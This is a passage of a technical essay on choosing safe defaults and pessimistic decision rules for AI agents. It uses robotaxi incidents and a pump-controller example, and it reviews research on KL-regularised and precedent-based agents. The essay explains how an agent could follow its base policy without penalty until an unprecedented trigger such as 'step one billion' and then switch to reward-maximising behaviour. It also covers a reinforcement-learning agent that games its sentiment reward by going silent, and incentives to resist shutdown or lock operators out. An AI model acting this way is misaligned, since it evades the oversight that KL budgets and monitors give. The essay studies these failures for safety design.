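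They also object that stepwise inaction removes good reasons for undoing things as well as bad ones. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. The ordinary inaction baseline would give it a reason to close the door, but the agent might also return the shopping.

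Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should undo what was only a means to its task and leave alone the results people wanted. It should close the door it opened to go shopping, for example, but leave the intact vase on the conveyor belt alone. In 2020, Krakovna and other colleagues had proposed allowing all undoing but continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stayed done. Lindner and colleagues reply that this gives the agent a new reason to resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion. They suggest using a causal map of the task to separate means from results, but leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal.

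Recent work still relies on inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because an agent that doesn't act then receives no penalty. With this baseline, a pump controller could let the city flood without penalty, which would be a serious fault. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalise departures from a default action and increase the penalty after harmful outcomes. Their guarantee assumes that the default is harmless in every state, and they acknowledge that finding such a default can be difficult.

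Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the agent with a world in which nobody deployed it. In that world human operators would be running the pumps, whereas nobody runs them when an idle agent is in charge. An agent that does nothing can therefore be worse than no agent, and a baseline that treats the two as the same will hide the harm.

Marklund and colleagues also measure how bad an outcome is by comparing it with a second reference value, the value people would get from a world whose condition had nothing to do with their preferences. Suppose the city is worth 0.8 to its residents without the agent and 0.2 in that unrelated world. An agent that leaves it at 0.5 has undone half of the benefit. This is a good way to judge a default after working out its consequences, but it doesn't help a stuck agent decide what to do.

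### The Cruise pull-over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but hit her too, stopped with her trapped underneath, and then moved again.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car's software had two main responses to a collision. The car could pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on the kind of crash. The software mistook this crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian along the road.

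Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing of a Cruise robotaxi crash from two investigations that the company commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting a pedestrian and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the car had started moving again. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

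The manoeuvre may have served no purpose. When Cruise released the investigators' findings, it reported that a map error had also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the official definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk isn't minimal. The term also describes only the final state, and the car had to drive to reach it. It did so with the same mistaken picture of the crash that had made it choose to pull over. A default is an action, and it often runs when the system understands its surroundings badly, so a default that relies on accurate perception is a poor choice for a car that has just hit something.

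Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car wait briefly for remote help and not move until the system has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car. A few more seconds would have given Cruise's remote staff a chance to intervene. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have stayed still with the update.

Robotaxis had been stopping in the road and blocking traffic, and people had criticised the companies heavily for it. Koopman also suggests that this might have made designers want the car to move so quickly. Staying still can do harm too, as it did with another company's cars two years later.

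### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had set up the checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

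In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) said that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until somebody answers. The cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours after noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

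Those figures fit Waymo's explanation, since a car that drives on after a pause was probably waiting for an answer rather than broken down. But they don't prove it, because a car stuck in traffic would also drive on by itself, and Waymo acknowledges that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, which almost exactly matches the 4% of stops that remain in Waymo's count. The SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure must count stops, not cars, because only 829 cars were in the area.

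The people receiving requests also appear to have been overwhelmed. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for slow answers on this line as well. So the requests almost certainly did pile up. It is unclear how short-staffed Waymo was, because it wouldn't disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

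SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

### Why asking for help fails all at once

An example with invented numbers shows how a reliable system of asking for help can break down. A company has 600 cars and 15 remote workers, who can each answer one request a minute, or 900 an hour in total. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 300 requests an hour, so nobody waits long.

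In a blackout, each moving car sends two requests an hour. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would send 1,200 an hour, but only 900 can be answered, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 450 cars are still moving. At any moment the other 150 are standing still, and each wait lasts about ten minutes.

Now suppose that requests in a blackout are harder and take two minutes each instead of one. The workers can answer only 450 an hour, so the queue grows until 225 cars are moving. The other 375 wait about 50 minutes each, five times as long as before.

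With half as many cars, the original blackout would have produced at most 600 requests an hour, well within the workers' capacity. This may be why Waymo's checks worked in earlier, smaller outages. A default can work for years and then fail because the fleet has grown and one event causes every car to send a request at the same time.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. A post at Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and technology, describes how some of the stalled robotaxis blocked others. Remote workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

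Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo manager says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there won't need to send these requests. In effect, Waymo now has different defaults for a single broken signal and a regional blackout.

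### A procedure for choosing a default

1. **List the states in which the default may trigger.** The list should include states in which the agent has misjudged the situation, such as a person under the car, and events that would trigger the default in many agents at once.
2. **Find the default's worst outcome in each state.** The designers should assume that the default runs for as long as help could take to arrive, not for the average time.
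3. **Check that somebody can reverse it.** A parked car can start again, but nobody can reverse an injury. It also matters whether a person can interrupt the default partway through.
4. **Check the capacity of whoever receives the handover.** The number to plan for is how many requests arrive when every agent asks together. Suppose six pump stations share the operator who takes two hours to arrive, and each station then takes half an hour. In a citywide storm, the sixth station waits four and a half hours. With a 40 cm margin, its pumps can safely stay off only if the water rises by less than about 9 cm an hour, compared with 20 cm for a station that has the operator to itself.
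5. **Choose different defaults for different states where needed.** If no default is acceptable in some state, the designers have to change something other than the agent.

The table applies the second step to one pump station with a two-hour wait for the operator. As before, the water rises 1 cm an hour in dry weather and 25 cm an hour in a storm. The outcomes for doing nothing assume the pumps are already off or on, whichever is worse.

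| State | Stop | Do nothing | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | Water rises 2 cm | Water rises 2 cm | No harm |
| Storm | Homes flood after 96 minutes | Homes flood after 96 minutes | No harm |
| Burst main, dry weather | Water rises 2 cm | Pumps flood a street | Pumps flood a street |
| Burst main, storm | Homes flood after 96 minutes | Pumps flood a street | Pumps flood a street |
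| Float stuck low, storm | Homes flood after 96 minutes | Homes flood after 96 minutes | Homes flood after 96 minutes |

The float switch is the best default unless a main has burst. If one has burst in dry weather, stopping is better. Every default does damage in the last two rows. The designers could fix the first of these rows by having an operator who can arrive within 96 minutes or by building a second outlet. They could fix the second by adding a spare float.

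A controller with two defaults needs a way to tell the states apart, such as a gauge that detects the drop in pressure when a main bursts. Cruise's car also had different defaults for different crashes, and it applied the wrong one because it misclassified the crash. The designers should therefore consider what happens if the gauge is wrong. If it falsely indicates a burst main during a storm, the controller stops the pumps and homes flood.

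A time limit can help here. The controller could stop the pumps for ten minutes while it checks a second gauge. Even in the storm, the water would rise only about 4 cm in that time. If the second gauge showed normal pressure, the float switch would take over.

The right time limit depends on the situation. A robotaxi that has waited a minute for an answer at a traffic light that has lost power could park out of the way, as Waymo eventually told its fleet to do. A robotaxi that has just hit someone should stay still until a person has checked that it is safe to move, however long that takes.

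## Deciding what counts as known behaviour

A default takes over only when the agent can't choose. If the agent thinks a situation is familiar, it acts without asking anyone, so what it counts as familiar matters a lot. No two situations are identical, so a rule like "Do only what someone has safely done before" needs a way to group them into kinds. That grouping determines what the agent may do, and therefore how cautious the rule is.

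### One fire, several precedents

Suppose a fire broke out in the city's pump station one night, and the mentor cut the station's power. The pumps stopped, but nothing flooded because there was no rain. The agent could describe this event in several ways.

| Description | What it permits later |
|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Cutting it at any time |
| Cutting the power during an alarm | Cutting it whenever the agent suspects danger |
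| Cutting the power during a confirmed fire | Cutting it in any fire, even in a storm |
| Cutting the power during a confirmed fire in dry weather | Cutting it only in cases like the original |
| Cutting the power at 2:14 am on 3 March | Nothing, because that moment won't come again |

All five descriptions are true. The designers want the fourth, but nothing in the record shows that the weather mattered.

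A calculation shows how this can go wrong. Before the fire, the agent gives a weight of 0.90 to a world-model in which power cuts are harmless, 0.08 to one in which any power cut floods homes, and 0.02 to a third, true model in which power cuts flood homes only in storms. With β at 0.95, the worst-case set contains the first two models. If an alarm sounds in a storm, leaving the power on is worth 0.4 in every model, while cutting it is worth 0.6 if power cuts are harmless and 0 if they flood homes. The agent leaves the power on because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0 for cutting it.

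The fire rules out the model in which any power cut floods homes. The "harmless" model now has a weight of 0.90/0.92, or 0.978. That is more than β, so it is the only model left in the set. The next time an alarm sounds in a storm, the agent cuts the power and homes flood. The agent was safer before it observed the mentor, even though the mentor did nothing wrong. A β of 0.98 would have kept the true model in the set.

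Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent applies to each event separately, however narrowly the event is described. So "cutting the power in a storm" is still unprecedented after the fire, although "cutting the power" isn't. But a narrower event usually takes longer to describe, and as the earlier calculation showed, a longer description requires a higher β.

A higher β also brings in narrow descriptions that don't matter. "Running the pumps on day 500" might take about as many bits to describe as "cutting the power in a storm", and until day 500 it is just as unprecedented. An agent pessimistic enough to respect one of these precedents may respect both, and call the mentor on day 500 for no good reason. These false alarms are limited, because fewer than 1/(1 − β) world-models can each have a weight above 1 − β, but at a β of 0.999999 that limit is a million.

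A description's length depends on the programming language the designers use to express the agent's hypotheses. A language with a built-in term for storms would make the storm precedent easy to protect. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, see no clear basis for preferring one language to another.

The description can also leave out who acted. In Cohen and Hutter's formal setting, the history contains actions, observations and rewards, but not whether the mentor or the agent chose each action. If the mentor has cut the power, that therefore counts as a precedent for the agent cutting it, even if the mentor checked the weather forecast first and the agent wouldn't.

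### Familiar actions in unfamiliar proportions

Even with the right description, a precedent establishes only that something has happened, not how often it should happen. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether their agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, but they found a simple case in which it doesn't.

The mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Both actions have plenty of precedent. But whatever the agent's β, with probability 1 it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

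This follows from the result that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Suppose the agent has just chosen tails. If it then alternated between heads and tails, the value of the whole sequence would be slightly below 0.75 (about 0.737 when γ is 0.9), because the low reward comes first and later rewards count for less. The agent has to make up the difference with extra heads within a limited number of steps.

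An outside observer could detect this. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. Each heads multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.2, so 26 heads in a row would make the observer more than 99% sure of a bias. If the coin is fair, the chance that the observer ever becomes that sure of a bias is at most about 1%.

"The observer becomes 99% sure" is an event without precedent. By the theorem on precedent, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not be the one to cause it first, yet in this example it happens with probability 1. These results can both be true because the agent's choices bring the tally close to the 99% threshold, and then one of the mentor's own fair flips pushes it over.

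The pump controller could do something similar with power cuts. If the mentor cuts the power in 1% of alarms and the agent cuts it in all of them, each cut has a precedent, but cutting the power at every alarm doesn't.

### Measuring distance from a trusted policy

Designers can discourage such changes by penalising the agent for departing from a base policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single choice, the divergence of the agent's policy P from the base policy B is

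KL(P‖B) = sum over all actions a of P(a) × ln(P(a)/B(a))

The unit of divergence is the nat. If the base policy cuts the power in 1% of alarms, an agent that always cuts it has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per alarm, and one that cuts it half the time has about 1.6. The expected divergences add up over many steps, and the total is the evidence an observer can expect to get that P is acting rather than B.

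KL divergence is useful for safety because it is infinite for any policy that might take an action the base policy never takes. Other measures lack this property. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, an agent could move 10% of its probability to the highest-reward action, even if the base policy never took it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise reward.

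*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) states that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularisation, which penalises a model for departing from a base model that predicts text. This is no longer the only practical method. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training methods that omit the penalty.

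Where developers do use it, they face the problem that a base model only imitates the people they trust. Suppose a trusted operator never cuts the power. An imitator trained on the operator's responses to 198 alarms uses Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to something that hasn't happened in n trials. It therefore predicts a power cut in 0.5% of alarms. By the usual standard this is an excellent imitator, since the operator's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats per alarm. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent will cut the power in about 1 alarm in 200 and the operator never would.

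Cohen and colleagues give a general version of this example, using a coin that never lands on one side under the trusted policy, and show that it holds however small the first two divergences are. The problem arises from the direction in which divergence is measured. Training an imitator makes KL(operator‖imitator) small, which penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out things the operator does but only slightly for allowing things the operator never does.

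### A cheap switch after something new

An agent that cut the power at every alarm would still use up 5.3 nats each time, so a long run of power cuts would use up a large total. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that an agent can use up nats only once and then take any actions it chooses.

The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the trusted people. Each model's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its program. Take any of these models and an event E that hasn't happened yet. Another model in the collection behaves identically until E happens, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Its program is longer by at most

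Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and U is the function the agent maximises. The number u combines the value the new policy must reach with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies and a few other instructions.

The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. When E happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief is therefore on models that switch. An agent that makes the same switch diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life.

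If Δ were 100, this would be 69 nats. At the earlier rate per power cut, that would allow only 13 power cuts, but it would allow an unlimited number of actions after the switch. Over a million steps, it would average 0.00007 nats per step, which would look like almost perfect imitation.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved, or on how much of their behaviour the imitator saw. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that this barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone supplies such events. "Step one billion" is a very short description of something that won't happen for a long time. An agent could follow its base policy until then, without penalty, and then switch.

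The proof resembles that of the theorem on precedent, but an unlikely model has the opposite effect. One unlikely model in the worst-case set can prevent Cohen and Hutter's agent from following a plan. When an agent is instead regularised to a Bayesian imitator, an unlikely model in which people start maximising reward after E allows the agent to do the same.

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within a certain budget, but not that an agent would find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if nearly maximum reward requires something bad, such as taking control of the reward. Real language models are also far from ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment.

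### The teacher who stopped talking

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the sentiment of each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

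Mixtral was also the base policy. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They switched to a KL budget for each conversation, which they raised gradually during training. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

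The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for more replies. They used most of their budgets in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several silences, more silence was likely under Mixtral too, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for that change, and they were silent less consistently.

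Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A low average divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, and they recommend monitoring the total divergence.

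A budget of 10 nats can turn an outcome with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, as seems likely, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitated them, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure this.

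The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can use a small budget to push its base policy into a simple pattern that the base policy then helps to maintain. But no unprecedented event triggered the switch to silence, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, whereas in the theorem the new policy has a short description because it maximises reward.

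### What later experiments found

Reinforcement learning often amplifies one pattern from a base model. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics data with recognisable formats, then applied reinforcement learning. Even with a KL penalty, a model with 150 million parameters came to use one format almost exclusively during its first pass through the training questions. With a penalty ten times larger, the model still gave some answers in another format and was about as accurate.

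Simplicity doesn't fully explain which pattern becomes dominant. The 150-million-parameter models mostly produced simple, code-like answers, but models with a billion parameters tended to use ordinary language. *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes amplification to the choice of training problems. In its experiments, training matched each type of problem to the reasoning pattern that solved it best. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems were of one type, about the same percentage of the reasoning ended up following the pattern that suited that type. This explanation is less worrying, but the dominant pattern still may not be one the demonstrators would have used.

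Theory also helps to explain why a fixed penalty can fail. As *GARDO* (2025) sets out, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ gives each output a probability proportional to

B(output) × exp(reward/λ)

If two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, their rewards differ by 0.1 and the KL penalty has weight λ = 0.01, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for whole reasoning strategies. With any fixed penalty, a large enough gap in reward puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy. In the paper's experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed even in models trained with a KL penalty.

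These penalties can still be useful. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the penalties suppress emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. But they also made it significantly harder for models to learn harmless tasks unlike what they already knew, because a penalty on novelty applies whether the novelty is useful or dangerous.

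Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved the performance of an agent with an ordinary learned reward but worsened that of an agent with a pessimistic one. None of these experiments tests the theorem's most worrying case, in which an agent waits for a first-of-its-kind event and then changes its behaviour.

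### Allowing only what every plausible model allows

Cohen and colleagues replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model. Suppose three models of the operator are still plausible, with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Under these models, the chance of a power cut during the current alarm is 0%, 2% and 30% respectively. An ordinary Bayesian imitator takes the weighted average, about 1%, so an agent that is certain to cut the power uses 4.6 nats of its budget. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest figure, 0%, so no finite budget allows the agent to cut the power.

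If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the true probability. The pessimistic imitator uses these lowest probabilities, so the agent's divergence from it is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, and limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

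This protects strongly against actions the demonstrator would never take, but much less against those the demonstrator rarely takes. If the demonstrator cuts the power in 1 of every 22,000 alarms, an agent with a budget of 10 nats can still cut it with certainty in one alarm of its choice.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* does include a bound for unlikely events when the pessimistic imitator acts alone, but it is extremely weak. With the earlier figures (a starting weight of 0.01 for the correct model and a threshold α of 0.0001) and three actions, the bound guarantees something even for a single step only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁸⁴⁰⁰⁰. The mentor's response to the fire is therefore a problem for this design too. The imitator must have learned that the mentor never cuts the power in a storm, not just that the mentor rarely cuts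 it.

The other drawback is that the pessimistic imitator may assign zero probability to every action. Suppose one plausible model predicts with certainty that the operator would cut the power, another that the operator would leave it on, and a third that the operator would switch to a backup supply. The lowest probability for each action is then zero, so the agent may take none of them. Cohen and colleagues would let it decline to choose and, ideally, ask a human demonstrator. If nobody is available, the agent cannot choose an action, and what happens next depends on the default.

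In an easy problem, the imitator doesn't need to ask for help often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee. At one point, plausible models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for a particular recommendation, so the imitator used 0.11. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever left. But the true model of the employee was always among the candidates, which is much harder to ensure when imitating a real person.

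*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar method that works with existing models. The method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. The chance that it returns an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

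Suppose three models control the pumps. The first operates them with probability 0.9 and stands by with probability 0.1. For the second, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The third is faulty and always locks everyone out. If the system took the lowest probability for each command, all three commands would get zero, so one faulty model would stop the system from acting. With s set to 2, each attempt has a 45% chance of producing a command, which is never the lockout. After four attempts, the system abstains only 9% of the time.

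Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its images. The method never returned one of those images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. The bad source was deliberately easy to catch, since it gave all its probability to its own images. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially on long outputs, which would make the method abstain most of the time. The method seems better suited to a controller with a few possible commands. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a liveness property, which in distributed computing is a guarantee that a system keeps making progress.

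### Auditing a record of demonstrations

Before relying on precedent, a reviewer should check which emergencies the record contains and how many of each. If the mentor handled 30 similar alarms without cutting the power, the mentor's true rate of power cuts could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Getting the upper limit below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such alarms. Few pump stations will have that many on record, so it would be better to ask the mentor whether cutting the power is ever acceptable, and when.

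For each drastic act in the record, the reviewer should note who chose it, what they knew, and what they did beforehand. The log should separate the mentor's actions from the agent's, because the pessimistic imitator learns about the mentor only from actions the mentor chose. If the log mixes the two, the agent could treat its own mistakes as examples to follow.

The reviewer can then test how the agent generalises by changing one detail of a recorded emergency at a time. The table gives invented results for two agents that both learned from the fire.

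| Simulated case | Mentor | Agent with a broad precedent | Agent with a narrow precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original fire | Cuts the power | Cuts the power | Cuts the power |
| The same fire on a different weekday | Cuts the power | Cuts the power | Asks |
| A smoke alarm but no confirmed fire | Sends someone to look | Cuts the power | Asks |
| The same fire during a storm | Leaves the power on | Cuts the power | Asks |

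The broad precedent is dangerous in the last two cases. The narrow one is safe if somebody answers the agent's questions, but some of them will be about details that don't matter, such as the weekday.

Running many ordinary alarms is also useful for comparing proportions, as the observer did with the coin. Suppose the mentor cuts the power in 1% of alarms and the agent does so in 5 out of 100. If the agent's true rate were also 1%, the chance of it cutting the power 5 or more times would be only about 0.3%.

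The way to fix a broad precedent depends on the agent's design. An imitator could learn from a drill in which the mentor faces a fire in a storm and leaves the power on. That wouldn't help Cohen and Hutter's agent in the earlier calculation, because it can't learn what happens when the pumps stop by watching them run. Its designers would have to give the danger more weight from the start. If the model in which power cuts flood homes only in storms had started with a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.02, with the difference taken from the "harmless" model, it would have stayed in the worst-case set after the fire, and the agent would have left the power on.

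## Setting how much pessimism to use, and about what

Giving the storm world a starting weight of 0.10 would have prevented the bad power cut, but only designers who had already thought of that storm would have known to do it. Most proposals for reducing the influence of the worst case change something more general, such as which worlds the agent considers, how it combines them, or which questions it is pessimistic about.

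### Deciding which worlds are plausible enough

Cohen and Hutter's β determines which worlds enter the set by their share of the agent's belief, so the selection depends on how finely the designers divide up the possibilities. In the pump example, the designers could split the ordinary day, weighted at 0.90, into 90 nearly identical days weighted at 0.01 each. The saboteur world, at 0.04, would then be the most probable single model and the first to enter the set at any β.

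The adversary in *Safety cases for Pessimism* has a loss budget instead. It can propose any world-model whose loss is close to the best model's. If the loss measures only how badly a model predicted past data, splitting the ordinary day makes no difference, because each copy predicts as well as the original.

Someone still has to choose the size of the budget. Suppose each pump world's extra loss is ln(0.90/w), where w is its weight. The agent operates the pumps when the budget is below 3.1, locks everyone out from 3.1, stands by from 3.4, and operates the pumps again from 3.8. From 4.5, the three actions tie. This is the same sequence that β produced, so a loss budget fixes the splitting problem but not the abrupt switches.

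The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed setting the budget by how easily a statistician could tell the usual model from the worst-case model. The statistician sees a record as long as the real one and has to say which model produced it. The detection-error probability is the average chance of a wrong answer. It is 50% if the models predict the same data and close to zero if their predictions clearly differ. The planner considers only worst-case models that keep this probability above a chosen level, such as 10%.

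Suppose a pump's daily output in the usual model is normally distributed, with an average of 50 units and a standard deviation of 5. With 100 days of records and a 10% detection error level, the planner should guard against an average as low as 48.7. With 10,000 days, the lowest average to guard against is 49.9. Because this method ties the amount of pessimism to the evidence, it works well for uncertain quantities like pump output. It doesn't help with a saboteur who hasn't acted yet, because the records would look the same with or without one, so the detection error is 50% however long the record is.

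### Mixing in the best case, or minimising regret

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a mix of its worst and best outcomes:

score = h × worst + (1 − h) × best

where h is between 0 and 1. With only the ordinary and saboteur worlds, operating the pumps scores 0.9 − 0.8h and locking everyone out scores 0.6 − 0.1h. The agent operates only if h is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. An expected-value maximiser switched at the same figure, because both plans do best on the ordinary day and worst with a saboteur, so h works like the saboteur's probability.

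An imaginary benefit can also distort Hurwicz's rule. Suppose the designers add a world in which a lockout is worth 1 and operating is worth 0.9. The lockout now scores 1 − 0.5h, which is higher than the score for operating at every h. Adding such a world would make no difference under maximin.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in the same year that people should minimise their largest regret. A plan's regret in a given world is how much less value it has there than the best plan for that world. The table gives the regrets for the pumps.

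| World | Operate | Stand by | Lock out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Saboteur | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Punished lockouts | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Flood | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Burst main | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest, first two worlds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Largest, all five worlds | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Minimax regret picks the lockout with only the first two worlds, but it picks operating with all five, where maximin had a tie. The next table compares the rules as the designers add worlds, using an h of 0.5 for Hurwicz.

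| Worlds included | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Operate | Operate | Operate |
| + saboteur | Lock out | Lock out | Lock out |
| + punished lockouts | Stand by | Tie between operate and stand by | Operate |
| + flood | Operate | Operate | Operate |
| + burst main | Three-way tie | Operate | Operate |

Both alternatives are steadier than maximin, but an agent using any of the three rules locks the operators out when the saboteur is the only threat on its list. The designers still have to choose the worlds it considers, whichever rule they use.

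Regret does have two advantages. A hopeless world, where every plan scores zero, adds no regret to any plan, so it can't cause a tie. Regret also includes what is lost by taking a precaution. In the fuel store example, the maximin agent burned all the fuel, but an agent that minimises its largest regret would burn 30% of it, which limits its regret to 0.21 whether or not there is an enemy.

However, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the pump controller could also open an emergency spillway, which is worth 1 if a main has burst and 0 in the other four worlds. The largest regret is now 1 for operating or locking out, 0.9 for the spillway and 0.8 for standing by. Adding the spillway therefore makes the agent idle the pumps, because standing by now has the smallest maximum regret.

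### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Financial risk managers often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. It reflects both how bad a possibility is and how likely it is. The table shows CVaR for the pumps, using the original beliefs and treating each world's value as a single outcome.

| Share of cases averaged | Operate | Stand by | Lock out | Choice |
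|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (expected value) | 0.857 | 0.478 | 0.574 | Operate |
| Worst 10% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Operate |
| Worst 5% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Stand by |
| Worst 2% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Operate |
| Worst 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |

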